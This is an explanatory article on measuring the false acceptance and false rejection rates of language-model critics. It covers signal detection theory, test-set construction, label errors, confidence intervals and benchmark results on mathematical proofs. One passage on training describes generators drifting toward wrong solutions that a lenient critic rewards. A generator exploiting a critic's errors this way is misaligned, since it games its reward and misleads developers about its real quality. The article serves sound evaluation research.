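# False acceptance and false rejection in language-model critics

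## What a critic does and the two ways it can be wrong

A language-model critic is a large language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The terms verifier, judge, validator and grader mean much the same thing. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator, and when one model both writes and checks a solution, this is called self-verification. The critic's final decision to accept or reject is its verdict, which can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance occurs when the critic accepts a solution that contains an error, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a correct solution. Most critics make one of these errors more often than the other, and accuracy, the usual single measure of a critic's quality, does not show which.

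### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

In the simplest setup, the critic sees only a problem and a candidate answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, prompted off-the-shelf models to reason in writing about the answer and then label it "correct" or "incorrect". For code, the critic sees a description of what a function should do and the function itself. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether the function satisfied the description, with no tests to run.

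Other critics also get a reference answer, so much of their job is comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic checks used to reward models during training, separates these critics from two kinds of checker that need no language model. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test by rule whether it equals the reference, and execution-based checkers run the program against its tests. When there is neither a reference nor a test, as with most written proofs, a critic has to find any flaw unaided or decide that there is none.

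Many critics return more than a verdict. The critic in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives a confidence from 0 to 100, a reason and the evidence behind it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, which experts annotated step by step. The critic labels every step, and the whole solution counts as wrong if any step is marked wrong. The solutions average about nine steps. Under this rule, a critic that wrongly flagged 3% of sound steps would reject about a quarter of fully correct nine-step solutions, if its errors were independent.

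Sometimes a critic returns no usable verdict because its output is malformed or it runs out of time. Lu and colleagues discarded these cases. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated checking programs, keeps them in the denominator and gives them no credit. A critic that often fails to answer will look better when these cases are discarded.

Critics do four main jobs, and the effects of an error differ between them. The simplest job is filtering, where a generator keeps producing drafts until the critic accepts one. Lu and colleagues point out that with unlimited drafts, the chance that the accepted answer is right converges to the critic's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. A false rejection then only means generating another draft, but a false acceptance gives the user a wrong answer. In other filtering tasks, false rejection can be the more serious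 error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a search for rare valid solutions in which the critic screens candidates before human experts read them. The experts never see a valid solution that the critic rejects, so the goal is to reject as many invalid candidates as possible while keeping false rejections under a low limit.

In training, the critic's verdict becomes a reward. The generator produces many solutions, and an algorithm makes solutions like the accepted ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a proof-writing model against a critic this way. A critic's false acceptances do not average out under such training. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls them "attractors" because the generator drifts toward wrong solutions that the critic accepts.

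A critic's third job is grading. Developers who want to know how good a new model is, but cannot pay people to mark its output, have a critic mark it, and a lenient critic then overstates the model's quality. The fourth job is reviewing work for a human reader, and OpenAI balances the two kinds of error differently here than in training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI wants training-time checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms. For the code reviewer that developers see, it deliberately gave up some detections, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

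### Four outcomes and two rates

A solution is either correct or incorrect, and the critic either accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. Two are errors, and each has its own rate:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the critic accepts.
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that the critic rejects.

The false acceptance rate is calculated only from incorrect solutions, so a test set of only correct solutions can't be used to measure it, however large the set. Adding more solutions of the same sort to just the correct or just the incorrect group changes neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate.

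Both rates also depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that this is a choice, because a solution can reach the right answer through a flawed step. Accepting such a solution is a false acceptance if the reasoning has to be valid, but not if only the final answer counts. Pandit and colleagues take the strict view, under which a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. A critic can therefore have two accurate false acceptance rates on the same solutions, one for each standard.

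### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" rather than "false acceptance" and "false rejection", and they differ on what counts as a positive. Lu and colleagues, like Jin and Chen, count acceptance as a positive, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the critic accepts. Others treat the critic as an error detector, so a positive is a detected flaw and a false positive is a sound solution that the critic wrongly flags. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, uses "positive" in this second sense.

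The clash can occur over a single dataset. Pandit and colleagues treat acceptance as positive on Hard2Verify. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use the same 200 solutions but treat "contains error" as positive. They find that false positives increase as they require more independent runs to approve a proof, meaning that more correct proofs are rejected. A reader using the first convention would wrongly conclude that extra checking lets more bad proofs through.

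The same confusion affects the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), the shares of positives and negatives that the critic gets right. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which studies critics that grade feedback on student programs, uses both rates and treats acceptance as positive.

| Work | What counts as positive | Term for false acceptance | Term for false rejection |
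|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | accepting | false positive | false negative |
| Jin and Chen | accepting | false positive, "unsafe acceptance" | false negative, "over-correction" |
| Pandit and colleagues; Jain and colleagues | accepting | shortfall of TNR from 100% | shortfall of TPR from 100% |
| Barkallah and colleagues; *Right Is Not Enough* | finding an error | false negative | false positive |
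| Chen and colleagues | rejecting | miss | false alarm |

Precision and recall also depend on which class counts as the positive. When a flaw is the positive, recall is the share of flaws that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are justified. Precision's denominator is the number of items the critic flagged (or accepted), not the number that were actually flawed (or correct), so precision is not the complement of the false rejection rate under either convention. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) has the plainer terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate" in its glossary, but it applies them to single items on a marking checklist, not to whole solutions.

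### Why accuracy hides the asymmetry

Suppose a critic accepts 95% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones. Its false rejection rate is 5% and its false acceptance rate is 40%, so it is eight times as likely to accept an incorrect solution as to reject a correct one. Suppose it then judges two sets of 1,000 solutions that differ only in their base rate, the share of solutions that are correct.

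| | 700 correct, 300 incorrect | 300 correct, 700 incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions it accepts | 665 | 285 |
| Correct solutions it rejects | 35 | 15 |
| Incorrect solutions it accepts | 120 | 280 |
| Incorrect solutions it rejects | 180 | 420 |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Share of its acceptances that are right | 84.7% | 50.4% |
| Share of its rejections that are right | 83.7% | 96.6% |

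On the first pile, about 84% of the critic's acceptances and about 84% of its rejections are right. Those figures don't reveal that it accepts two of every five wrong solutions. On the second pile, the critic has the same two error rates, but only about half of its acceptances are right, while its rejections are very reliable. The results differ because the two piles contain different shares of correct solutions.

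If a is the base rate, the critic's precision, meaning the share of its acceptances that are right, is 0.95a / (0.95a + 0.40(1 − a)). The second term in the denominator grows as correct solutions become scarce, so a critic that worked well with a strong generator on easy problems can become unreliable on hard ones with no change in its own behaviour. It may still be useful as a filter, which Lu and colleagues measure by verifier gain, the critic's precision minus the generator's accuracy. The invented critic's gain is 14.7 points on the first pile and 20.4 on the second, even though about half of the solutions it accepts from the second pile are wrong.

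A critic can also score well by accepting everything. It would be 70% accurate on the first pile. In Jain and colleagues' data, only about 7.5% of the human-marked items were invalid, so a critic that accepted everything would have been about 92.5% accurate.

The usual remedy is to score the two kinds of solution separately and combine the scores. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected, here (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5%. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two shares, 2 × 95 × 60 / (95 + 60) = 73.5%. The harmonic mean sits closer to the smaller number, so balanced F1 penalises a critic that does much better on one kind of solution than the other. A critic that accepts everything gets 50% on balanced accuracy and zero on balanced F1. Neither measure depends on the base rate. Pandit and colleagues report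 both, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also uses balanced F1 for verdicts on whole proofs.

Balanced F1 is easy to confuse with ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and either might appear in a table under the heading "F1". Unlike balanced F1, ordinary F1 changes with the base rate and with the choice of positive. On the first pile, the invented critic's balanced F1 is 73.5%, while its ordinary F1 is 89.6% with acceptance as the positive and 69.9% with a flaw as the positive.

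*VerifierBench* rescales balanced accuracy so that a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect critic scores 100. The invented critic scores 55. Gupta and Joshi derive the same quantity, known as Youden's index, by analyzing training. If the critic's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct, an incorrect solution earns an average reward of 0.40 and a correct one 0.95. Training compares solutions to the same problem, so the common 0.40 cancels and only the gap of 0.55 provides a usable signal.

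Balanced accuracy, balanced F1 and Youden's index do not show whether a critic leans towards accepting or rejecting. All three would stay the same if the invented critic's error rates were swapped, so that it rejected 40% of correct solutions and accepted 5% of incorrect ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two small models on a related decision, whether a request warrants calling an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

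### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, replaces the two error rates with a measure of how well the critic tells good from bad and a measure of whether it leans toward accepting or rejecting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* lists medical tests and verdicts on defendants among its applications. Chen and colleagues apply it to critics because accuracy can rise when a critic gets better at detecting flaws or when it rejects more readily, and the two call for different responses.

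In signal detection theory, each solution produces some amount of evidence of a flaw. Incorrect solutions produce more on average, but the amount varies within both groups, and the two distributions overlap. The critic rejects a solution when the evidence exceeds a fixed point, called the criterion. Nobody observes this evidence directly. Researchers use the error rates to infer how far apart the distributions are and where the criterion lies, assuming that both distributions are normal curves of equal width.

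With rejection as the positive response, let H (the hit rate) be the share of incorrect solutions that the critic rejects, and let F be its false rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a distance: z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, and in a spreadsheet NORMSINV computes it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, are the standard reference for the calculations. Sensitivity and criterion are

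d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The invented critic has H = 0.60 and F = 0.05, so z(H) = 0.253 and z(F) = −1.645. Its sensitivity is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and its criterion is (1.645 − 0.253)/2, or about 0.70.

The d' of 1.90 means that the average incorrect solution shows 1.90 standard deviations more evidence of a flaw than the average correct one. A critic that could not tell them apart would have a d' of 0. This critic does a decent job, rating a random incorrect solution as worse than a random correct one about 91% of the time. The criterion of 0.70 puts the rejection point 0.70 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, so the critic requires a good deal of evidence before it rejects. A criterion of 0 would make the two error rates equal, and a negative one would mean that the critic rejects readily. The 40% false acceptance rate is therefore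 due in large part to the high rejection point, as well as to the critic's limited ability to tell incorrect solutions from correct ones.

Treating acceptance as the positive response leaves d' at 1.90 but changes c to −0.70. In signal detection theory, a "correct rejection" is a correct negative response, which for a flaw-detecting critic means accepting a correct solution.

If d' stays at 1.90 and the criterion moves, both error rates change, with H and F staying on the line z(H) = z(F) + d' (Tan and Pizlo's 2005 lecture notes). Plotting H against F gives a bowed curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table lists points on this curve for the invented critic. The row with c = 0.70 is the critic as first described, and the last two columns give the accuracy it would have on the two piles.

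| Criterion c | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy, 700 correct | Accuracy, 300 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | 1% | 67% | 79% | 53% |
| 0.70 | 5% | 40% | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.33 | 10% | 27% | 85% | 78% |
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 83% | 83% |
| −0.70 | 40% | 5% | 70.5% | 84.5% |

Every row describes a critic with the same ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. From the second row to the third, the critic rejects another 5% of correct solutions and catches another 13% of incorrect ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. Accuracy is an inconsistent guide because it favors a critic that leans toward accepting when most solutions are correct and toward rejecting when most are incorrect. Only a critic with a higher d', meaning a better ability to tell the two apart, can lower both error rates at once.

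The criterion is the less portable of the two numbers. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark. For example, if the invented critic keeps the same rejection point, it still rejects 5% of correct solutions. But if the incorrect solutions contain subtler errors and lie only 1.0 standard deviation from the correct ones, it accepts 74% of them. Its c rises from 0.70 to 1.14 because c is measured from the midpoint between correct and incorrect solutions, which has moved. The critic looks more reluctant to reject, though its rejection point hasn't changed. It is therefore safest to compare two critics' c values on the same solutions.

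The equal-width assumption can fail too, and one pair of error rates cannot reveal the failure, since any single pair fits some d' and some c. Confidence ratings help because they can provide more than one pair. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) treats each confidence level as a separate criterion, which gives several points on the curve from one critic. If those points, plotted as z(H) against z(F), lie on a line whose slope is not 1, the two distributions differ in width, and d' depends on where along the line one measures it. The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity without the equal-width assumption. A critic that never rejects a correct solution in the test has F = 0, for which z is infinite. Chen and colleagues apply the standard log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the error count and 1 to the total number of solutions before taking z, so a very large d' on a small test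 set is partly a product of the correction.

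## Building a test set that measures both errors

A critic's two error rates, and the d' and c computed from them, describe its performance on one test set. Whoever builds the test set decides where the wrong solutions come from, what counts as wrong, who applies the labels, how many right and wrong solutions to include, and what to do when the critic returns no readable verdict. Each of these decisions can raise or lower a measured error rate even when the critic stays the same.

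### Where the incorrect solutions come from

The easiest way to get an incorrect solution is to introduce an error into a correct one. For code, a program can swap an operator or flip a comparison. For prose or proofs, a language model can rewrite a sentence so that it contradicts the rest. The builder then knows exactly where the error is and can use the original to measure false rejection. However, critics usually catch planted errors more easily than the natural errors a generator makes while trying to solve the problem.

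The cleanest evidence comes from *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests critics on register-transfer-level code, the text from which engineers produce chip circuits. For each of 42 designs, it compares a bug that a language model made naturally with a planted bug that changes a single operator. Twelve critics together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve missed more natural bugs than planted ones. Using planted bugs therefore cut the measured false acceptance rate to about a third. The false rejection rate barely changed (22% and 21%), as expected, because both conditions used the same correct version of each design. The exact ratio between the two false acceptance rates is uncertain because each set of 504 verdicts covers only 42 designs.

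Other comparisons show wider gaps that are harder to interpret. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared models for reviewing code changes and reported an F1 of 0.847 with planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones alone. F1 combines the two kinds of error, and some of the real faults, such as slow database queries, depend on facts about the running system that the code change does not contain. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 machine-learning papers. Their best reviewing system found more than 70% of the contradictions that undermined a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it found 26% of the errors under a loose matching rule and 16% under a strict one. But the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics, which the system was not designed for, and some of the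 withdrawal notes were too vague to match against.

Planted errors may be easier to find partly because the edited text does not fit its surroundings. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions from Teo and colleagues did not fit the sentences around them. Careful planting can make errors look more natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience told synthetic bugs from real ones only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This does not establish that a critic's measured rates would match on synthetic and real bugs, because a bug that looks authentic to a programmer may still be easy for a critic to find.

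The measured false acceptance rate also depends on which kinds of errors are planted. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models that read images and text on finding flaws inserted into chains of reasoning, and missing premises were harder to detect than inconsistencies or fabrications. Teo and colleagues found that detection fell as contradictions moved away from a paper's main claims. A test set made mostly of blatant contradictions will therefore give a lower false acceptance rate than one made mostly of missing premises.

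Planting errors can also distort the false rejection rate, because the originals labeled correct may already contain errors. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) injects security vulnerabilities into code from GitHub and assumes that the code had none beforehand. If a critic finds a vulnerability that was already there, the scoring counts it as a false alarm.

The alternative is to let a generator attempt the problems and keep both its right and its wrong solutions. Both classes then come from the same model, so the critic can't separate them by style. The generator should be the model whose work the critic will check. A critic that verifies its own solutions should be tested on its own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests a model separately on injected errors and on errors the model produced. A critic that will check a stronger model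 should be tested on that model's mistakes, which are likely to be subtler than a weaker model's. Hard2Verify takes its solutions from strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Builders sometimes go further and keep only the errors that fooled a particular model. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did this in part of its collection. The collection is a useful source of annotated errors because the flaws in its datasets were obtained in different ways. The table shows four of these datasets with the error rates of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, when classifying each solution as correct or flawed.

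| Dataset | Source of the incorrect solutions | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medical exams) | GPT-4's own wrong answers, on questions chosen to be hard for it | 22% of 160 | 0% of 62 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate science) | GPT-4's arguments for a wrong answer, most of them revised by experts to be subtler | 4% of 191 | 45% of 191 |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science, finance) | Errors that GPT-4 planted in experts' solutions | 1% of 95 | 23% of 95 |
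| Python650 (programming) | Bugs that GPT-4 planted and then failed to spot | 2% of 317 | 3% of 316 |

On the medical questions o3-mini made only false acceptances, while on the science questions nearly all of its errors were false rejections. The two datasets differ in both their subject and the source of their errors, so the table can't isolate the effect of either. It does show that whether a critic tends toward false acceptance or false rejection on one dataset is a poor guide to which it tends toward on another. In the Python dataset, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had already passed every buggy program as correct, so that model's false acceptance rate there would be close to 100%. A test set filtered this way is fair only to critics that weren't used in the filtering, and perhaps not to models closely related to the one that was.

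### The final answer or every step

For problems with a checkable answer, the easiest way to label a solution is to compare its final answer with a reference and ignore the reasoning. A 2022 study of Minerva, a language model for mathematics, measured how often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning. The researchers took the model's answers to 100 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and read the reasoning behind the right ones. About 8% had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest of the five difficulty levels. For problems on which only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer, they estimated that about 30% of those successes had faulty reasoning.

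If a test set labeled solutions like Minerva's by their final answers, a critic that checked every step perfectly would appear to wrongly reject about 8% of the solutions labeled correct, and about 30% on the hardest problems. Minerva is an old model and these percentages will not carry over to current generators, but hard problems still give a generator more chances to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

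Recchia and colleagues also found flawed reasoning that reached the right answer in newer material. When GPT-4 planted errors in TheoremQA solutions, four of the 95 damaged solutions still ended in the right answer. In the programming set, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each program, and annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. On a subset of these flawed arguments, o3-mini named the same problem as the human expert in 24% of cases, and a second human expert did so in only 26%. Both figures were about 60% for the wider set of arguments that reached a wrong conclusion. Because experts so rarely agree on the flaws in arguments with a right conclusion, step-level labels for them need more than one reader.

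The critic's instructions have to match the standard the builder picks. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* uses IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to proof problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and counts only proofs with the full 7 points as correct. But its prompt tells the critic to accept a proof that has only minor, easily fixable issues. If the critic follows the prompt and accepts a proof worth 6 points, that may therefore count as a false acceptance.

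### Who applies the labels

Proofs have no reference answer, so people have to judge them, and people miss errors. In the same work, reviewers examined by hand the cases where a critic had rejected a proof that the graders had marked correct, and sorted them by type of objection. A critical objection identified a serious error or gap that the graders had missed, a minor one concerned a typo or an easily repaired slip, and an unfounded one came from the critic's misunderstanding.

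| Critic | Rejections reviewed | Critical | Minor | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eight of ten apparent false rejections were correct verdicts on wrong proofs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were actual false rejections. The reviewers had a stake in the result because they were testing their own checking method, which rejects a proof as soon as any of several checks finds a flaw. They did publish the cases they examined.

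Label errors of this kind penalise a critic for being good. Let m be the share of solutions labelled correct that are in fact wrong, R the critic's true false rejection rate, and D the share of the mislabelled solutions that it rejects. Then

measured false rejection rate = (1 − m)R + mD

Suppose 5% of the solutions labeled correct are wrong, and two critics both have a true false rejection rate of 3%. A strong critic that catches 90% of the hidden errors will have a measured rate of 7.4%, and a weak one that catches 20% will have a measured rate of 3.9%. The strong critic appears to reject correct solutions almost twice as often, although both reject them at the same rate. As the true false rejection rate R approaches zero, the measured rate approaches mD, the share of solutions that are mislabeled times the share of those the critic catches. For the best critics, the measured rate may therefore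 reflect the graders' errors more than the critic's.

GPT-5-mini's measured false rejection rate was 15% on the full benchmark under the same checking method. If the 20 reviewed cases are typical, half of those rejected proofs were wrong. Removing them from both the rejections and the pool of correct proofs gives 7.5/92.5, or about 8%. Under a stricter standard that also counts proofs with minor slips as incorrect, only the unfounded rejections, a fifth of the total, remain, and the rate is about 3%.

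Faulty labels can also inflate the false acceptance rate. In *RTLReviewBench*, most critics at first appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one specially trained generator, but this was largely due to faults in the simulation tests that supplied the labels. The tests had probably failed sound designs that the critics rightly accepted. The hand review of proofs examined only rejections, so it could lower the measured false rejection rate but could not show whether any false acceptances were mistakes by the graders. A fair audit samples both the critic's rejections of work labeled correct and its acceptances of work labeled wrong.

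Using two or more labellers helps identify unreliable labels. For the surgery questions in *FindTheFlaws*, two doctors reviewed every sentence, and Recchia and colleagues set aside the 479 of 2,383 sentences on which only one doctor saw a problem. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they cover the clearer cases, and a critic in use will also meet disputed ones.

Labellers' judgments may also depend on what they know about the model. Partway through the medical set, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the model they were marking did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% on the earlier questions to 58% on the later ones, while the other clinicians, taken together, did not shift. Labellers should also give their own verdict before seeing the critic's, because it could influence them too.

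### How many solutions of each kind

Each error rate has its own sample size. If 400 of the 440 solutions in a test set are correct, the false acceptance rate is measured on only the 40 incorrect ones. If the critic accepts 10 of those, the measured rate is 25%, but a wide range of true rates could plausibly have produced that result.

The Wilson interval is a standard answer that behaves well with small samples. For an observed proportion p among n solutions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

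(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a critic accepts 10 of 40 incorrect solutions, its observed false acceptance rate is 25%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 14% to 40%. If it accepts 100 of 400, the observed rate is the same, but the interval runs from 21.0% to 29.5%, about a third as wide.

| Solutions in the class | Interval if the observed rate is 5% | Interval if the observed rate is 25% |
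|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% to 17% | 14% to 40% |
| 100 | 2% to 11% | 18% to 34% |
| 400 | 3% to 8% | 21% to 29% |

A small sample can be enough to tell whether a critic's false acceptance rate is higher than its false rejection rate. If the critic accepts 10 of 40 incorrect solutions and rejects 20 of 400 correct ones, the 95% confidence intervals are 14–40% and 3–8%, which do not overlap. The same sample is too small to tell which of two similar critics has the lower false acceptance rate. When labelling is expensive, extra effort should go to the smaller class, which for a strong generator means finding more incorrect solutions.

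The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when a critic makes no errors. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed verdicts, can have the same problem because it cannot draw an error that never occurred. Recchia and colleagues use a bootstrap, and its interval for o3-mini, which accepted all 62 correct medical solutions, is 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result includes false rejection rates up to about 6%. For the hand review, the Wilson interval for the share of Gemini's rejections that exposed real errors is 49% to 94%. The interval reflects only sampling error. If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, enlarging the set at the same label error rate does not remove the resulting bias.

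### Missing verdicts and repeated runs

There is no agreed way to count a missing verdict, and Lu and colleagues and *VerifierBench* use different rules. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes a study in which models reviewed 30 documents and programs with planted errors. Of the 540 sessions with an outside reviewer, 14 failed, and the original scoring treated them as reviews that had found nothing. For a critic, this amounts to counting a crash as an acceptance, which raises the false acceptance rate and makes the false rejection rate look lower than it is. Eight of the 14 failures fell in a single condition of 90 sessions, so the rule also affected comparisons between conditions. Song excluded the failures but also reported the main results under the original scoring.

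Excluding missing verdicts is safe only if they are equally common for correct and incorrect solutions, and they may not be. GPT-4o produced badly formatted output for some of the Python programs in *FindTheFlaws*. Judging by the counts of scored programs, verdicts are missing for 18 of the 317 flawed programs and 2 of the 316 correct ones. Leaving out the missing verdicts gives a false acceptance rate of 42%. If all 18 had been acceptances, the rate would be 45%, and if all had been rejections, it would be 40%. Reporting these two limits shows how much the missing verdicts could matter. When the critic has a known use, it is better to score a missing verdict by what the surrounding system would do with it. For example, if a filter throws away any draft without a clear acceptance, an unreadable verdict on a correct solution is a false rejection.

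Running a critic several times on the same solution measures how much its verdicts vary, but it adds no new solutions. Three runs on 40 incorrect solutions produce 120 verdicts, but computing a Wilson interval with n = 120 would wrongly narrow it from 14–40% to 18–33%. Song ran each condition three times on each of the 30 items and averaged the runs for each item before testing, which keeps the sample size at 30. Several solutions to one problem may not be independent either, since a critic that misunderstands the problem may misjudge them all. Recchia and colleagues account for this by resampling whole problems instead of single solutions. Averaging over runs estimates how a single call behaves. Taking the majority verdict, or rejecting if any run rejects, creates a different critic, and its rates should be labeled separately.

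### What to state with the two rates

- The critic's exact model version, its settings and its full prompt, with the date of the runs.
- Which model or person wrote the correct solutions and which wrote the incorrect ones, and whether anyone planted the errors or filtered them by difficulty.
- Whether "correct" refers to the final answer or to every step.
- Who labelled the solutions, how often they disagreed, what happened to disputed cases, and the result of any audit of both kinds of disagreement with the critic.
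- The number of correct and of incorrect solutions, the number of distinct problems, and an interval for each rate.
- The number of missing verdicts in each class and the rule for scoring them.
- The number of runs per solution and how they became one figure.

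## Error rates on mathematics and proofs

Most critics tested on mathematics accept incorrect work more often than they reject correct work, sometimes more than twenty times as often. The strongest critics have error rates that are closer to equal, and a few clearly show the opposite pattern. The table below gives the measured results, all converted to false acceptance and false rejection rates.

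The first ten rows come from Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of 200 solutions to recent contest problems. The next six come from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested critics on 888 model-written, university-level proofs. These six rows include the newest critics in the table, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) used 300 short proofs in a simple formal language, a task from its benchmark suite ProofGrid. The last two pairs are second-hand, from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

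| Test set and year | What the critic had to return | Critic | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, single steps (2025) | Yes or no for every step | GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.6% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| | | gpt-oss-120b | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% |
| Hard2Verify, whole solutions (2025) | The same; one "no" rejects the solution | GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
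| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| | | gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 2.4% |
| AdvancedMathBench, whole proofs (2026) | Valid or invalid, with reasons | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| | | GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| | | gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
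| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |
| ProofGrid, formal proofs (2026) | Correct or not, with details of the first error | DeepSeek-V3 | at most 6% | at least 94% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 23% | about 57% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | at least 68% | at most 32% |
| MATH-500 (2026 survey) | Not stated | Unnamed language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Solutions with planted errors (2026 survey) | A score | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% |

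### Single steps and whole solutions

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 80 problems, made public in 2024 or 2025, from ten mathematical olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in separate steps. With access to the official solutions, 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The critics received the problem and the numbered steps, but not the official solution. Their instructions were to treat a step as incorrect if it contained an error or built on one, and to give their reasoning followed by a list of yes or no verdicts.

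Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97.5% of the correct steps but rejected only 43.7% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% and rejected 78.7%. GPT-5 distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones better (its sensitivity d' is 2.38, against 1.80 for Claude Sonnet 4), and it also needs less evidence before it rejects a step (its criterion c is 0.39, against 1.06). GPT-4.1 does worse than both models on both measures, with a d' of 1.03 and a c of 1.59.

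Pandit and colleagues found that all 23 prompted critics in their study accepted incorrect steps more often than they rejected correct ones. Critics with lower balanced F1 accepted a larger share of correct steps, approaching 100%, but rejected a smaller share of incorrect steps, approaching zero. Even a fairly strong open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted steps with obvious gaps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the missing generality.

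When one rejected step is enough to reject a whole solution, GPT-5 switches from leaning toward acceptance to leaning toward rejection. It accepts 85.7% of correct solutions and rejects 93.7% of incorrect ones (c = −0.23). Gemini 2.5 Pro also switches, and GPT-5-mini does so narrowly, with 17.1% false acceptance and 19.0% false rejection. The other 20 prompted critics still lean toward acceptance.

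The reversal is based on few solutions. The published percentages correspond to GPT-5 wrongly rejecting 6 of 42 correct solutions and wrongly accepting 10 of 158 incorrect ones. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap, at 7% to 28% for false rejection and 3% to 11% for false acceptance. Claude Sonnet 4 clearly leans toward false acceptance, since it wrongly accepted 65 of the 158 incorrect solutions and wrongly rejected 1 of the 42 correct ones.

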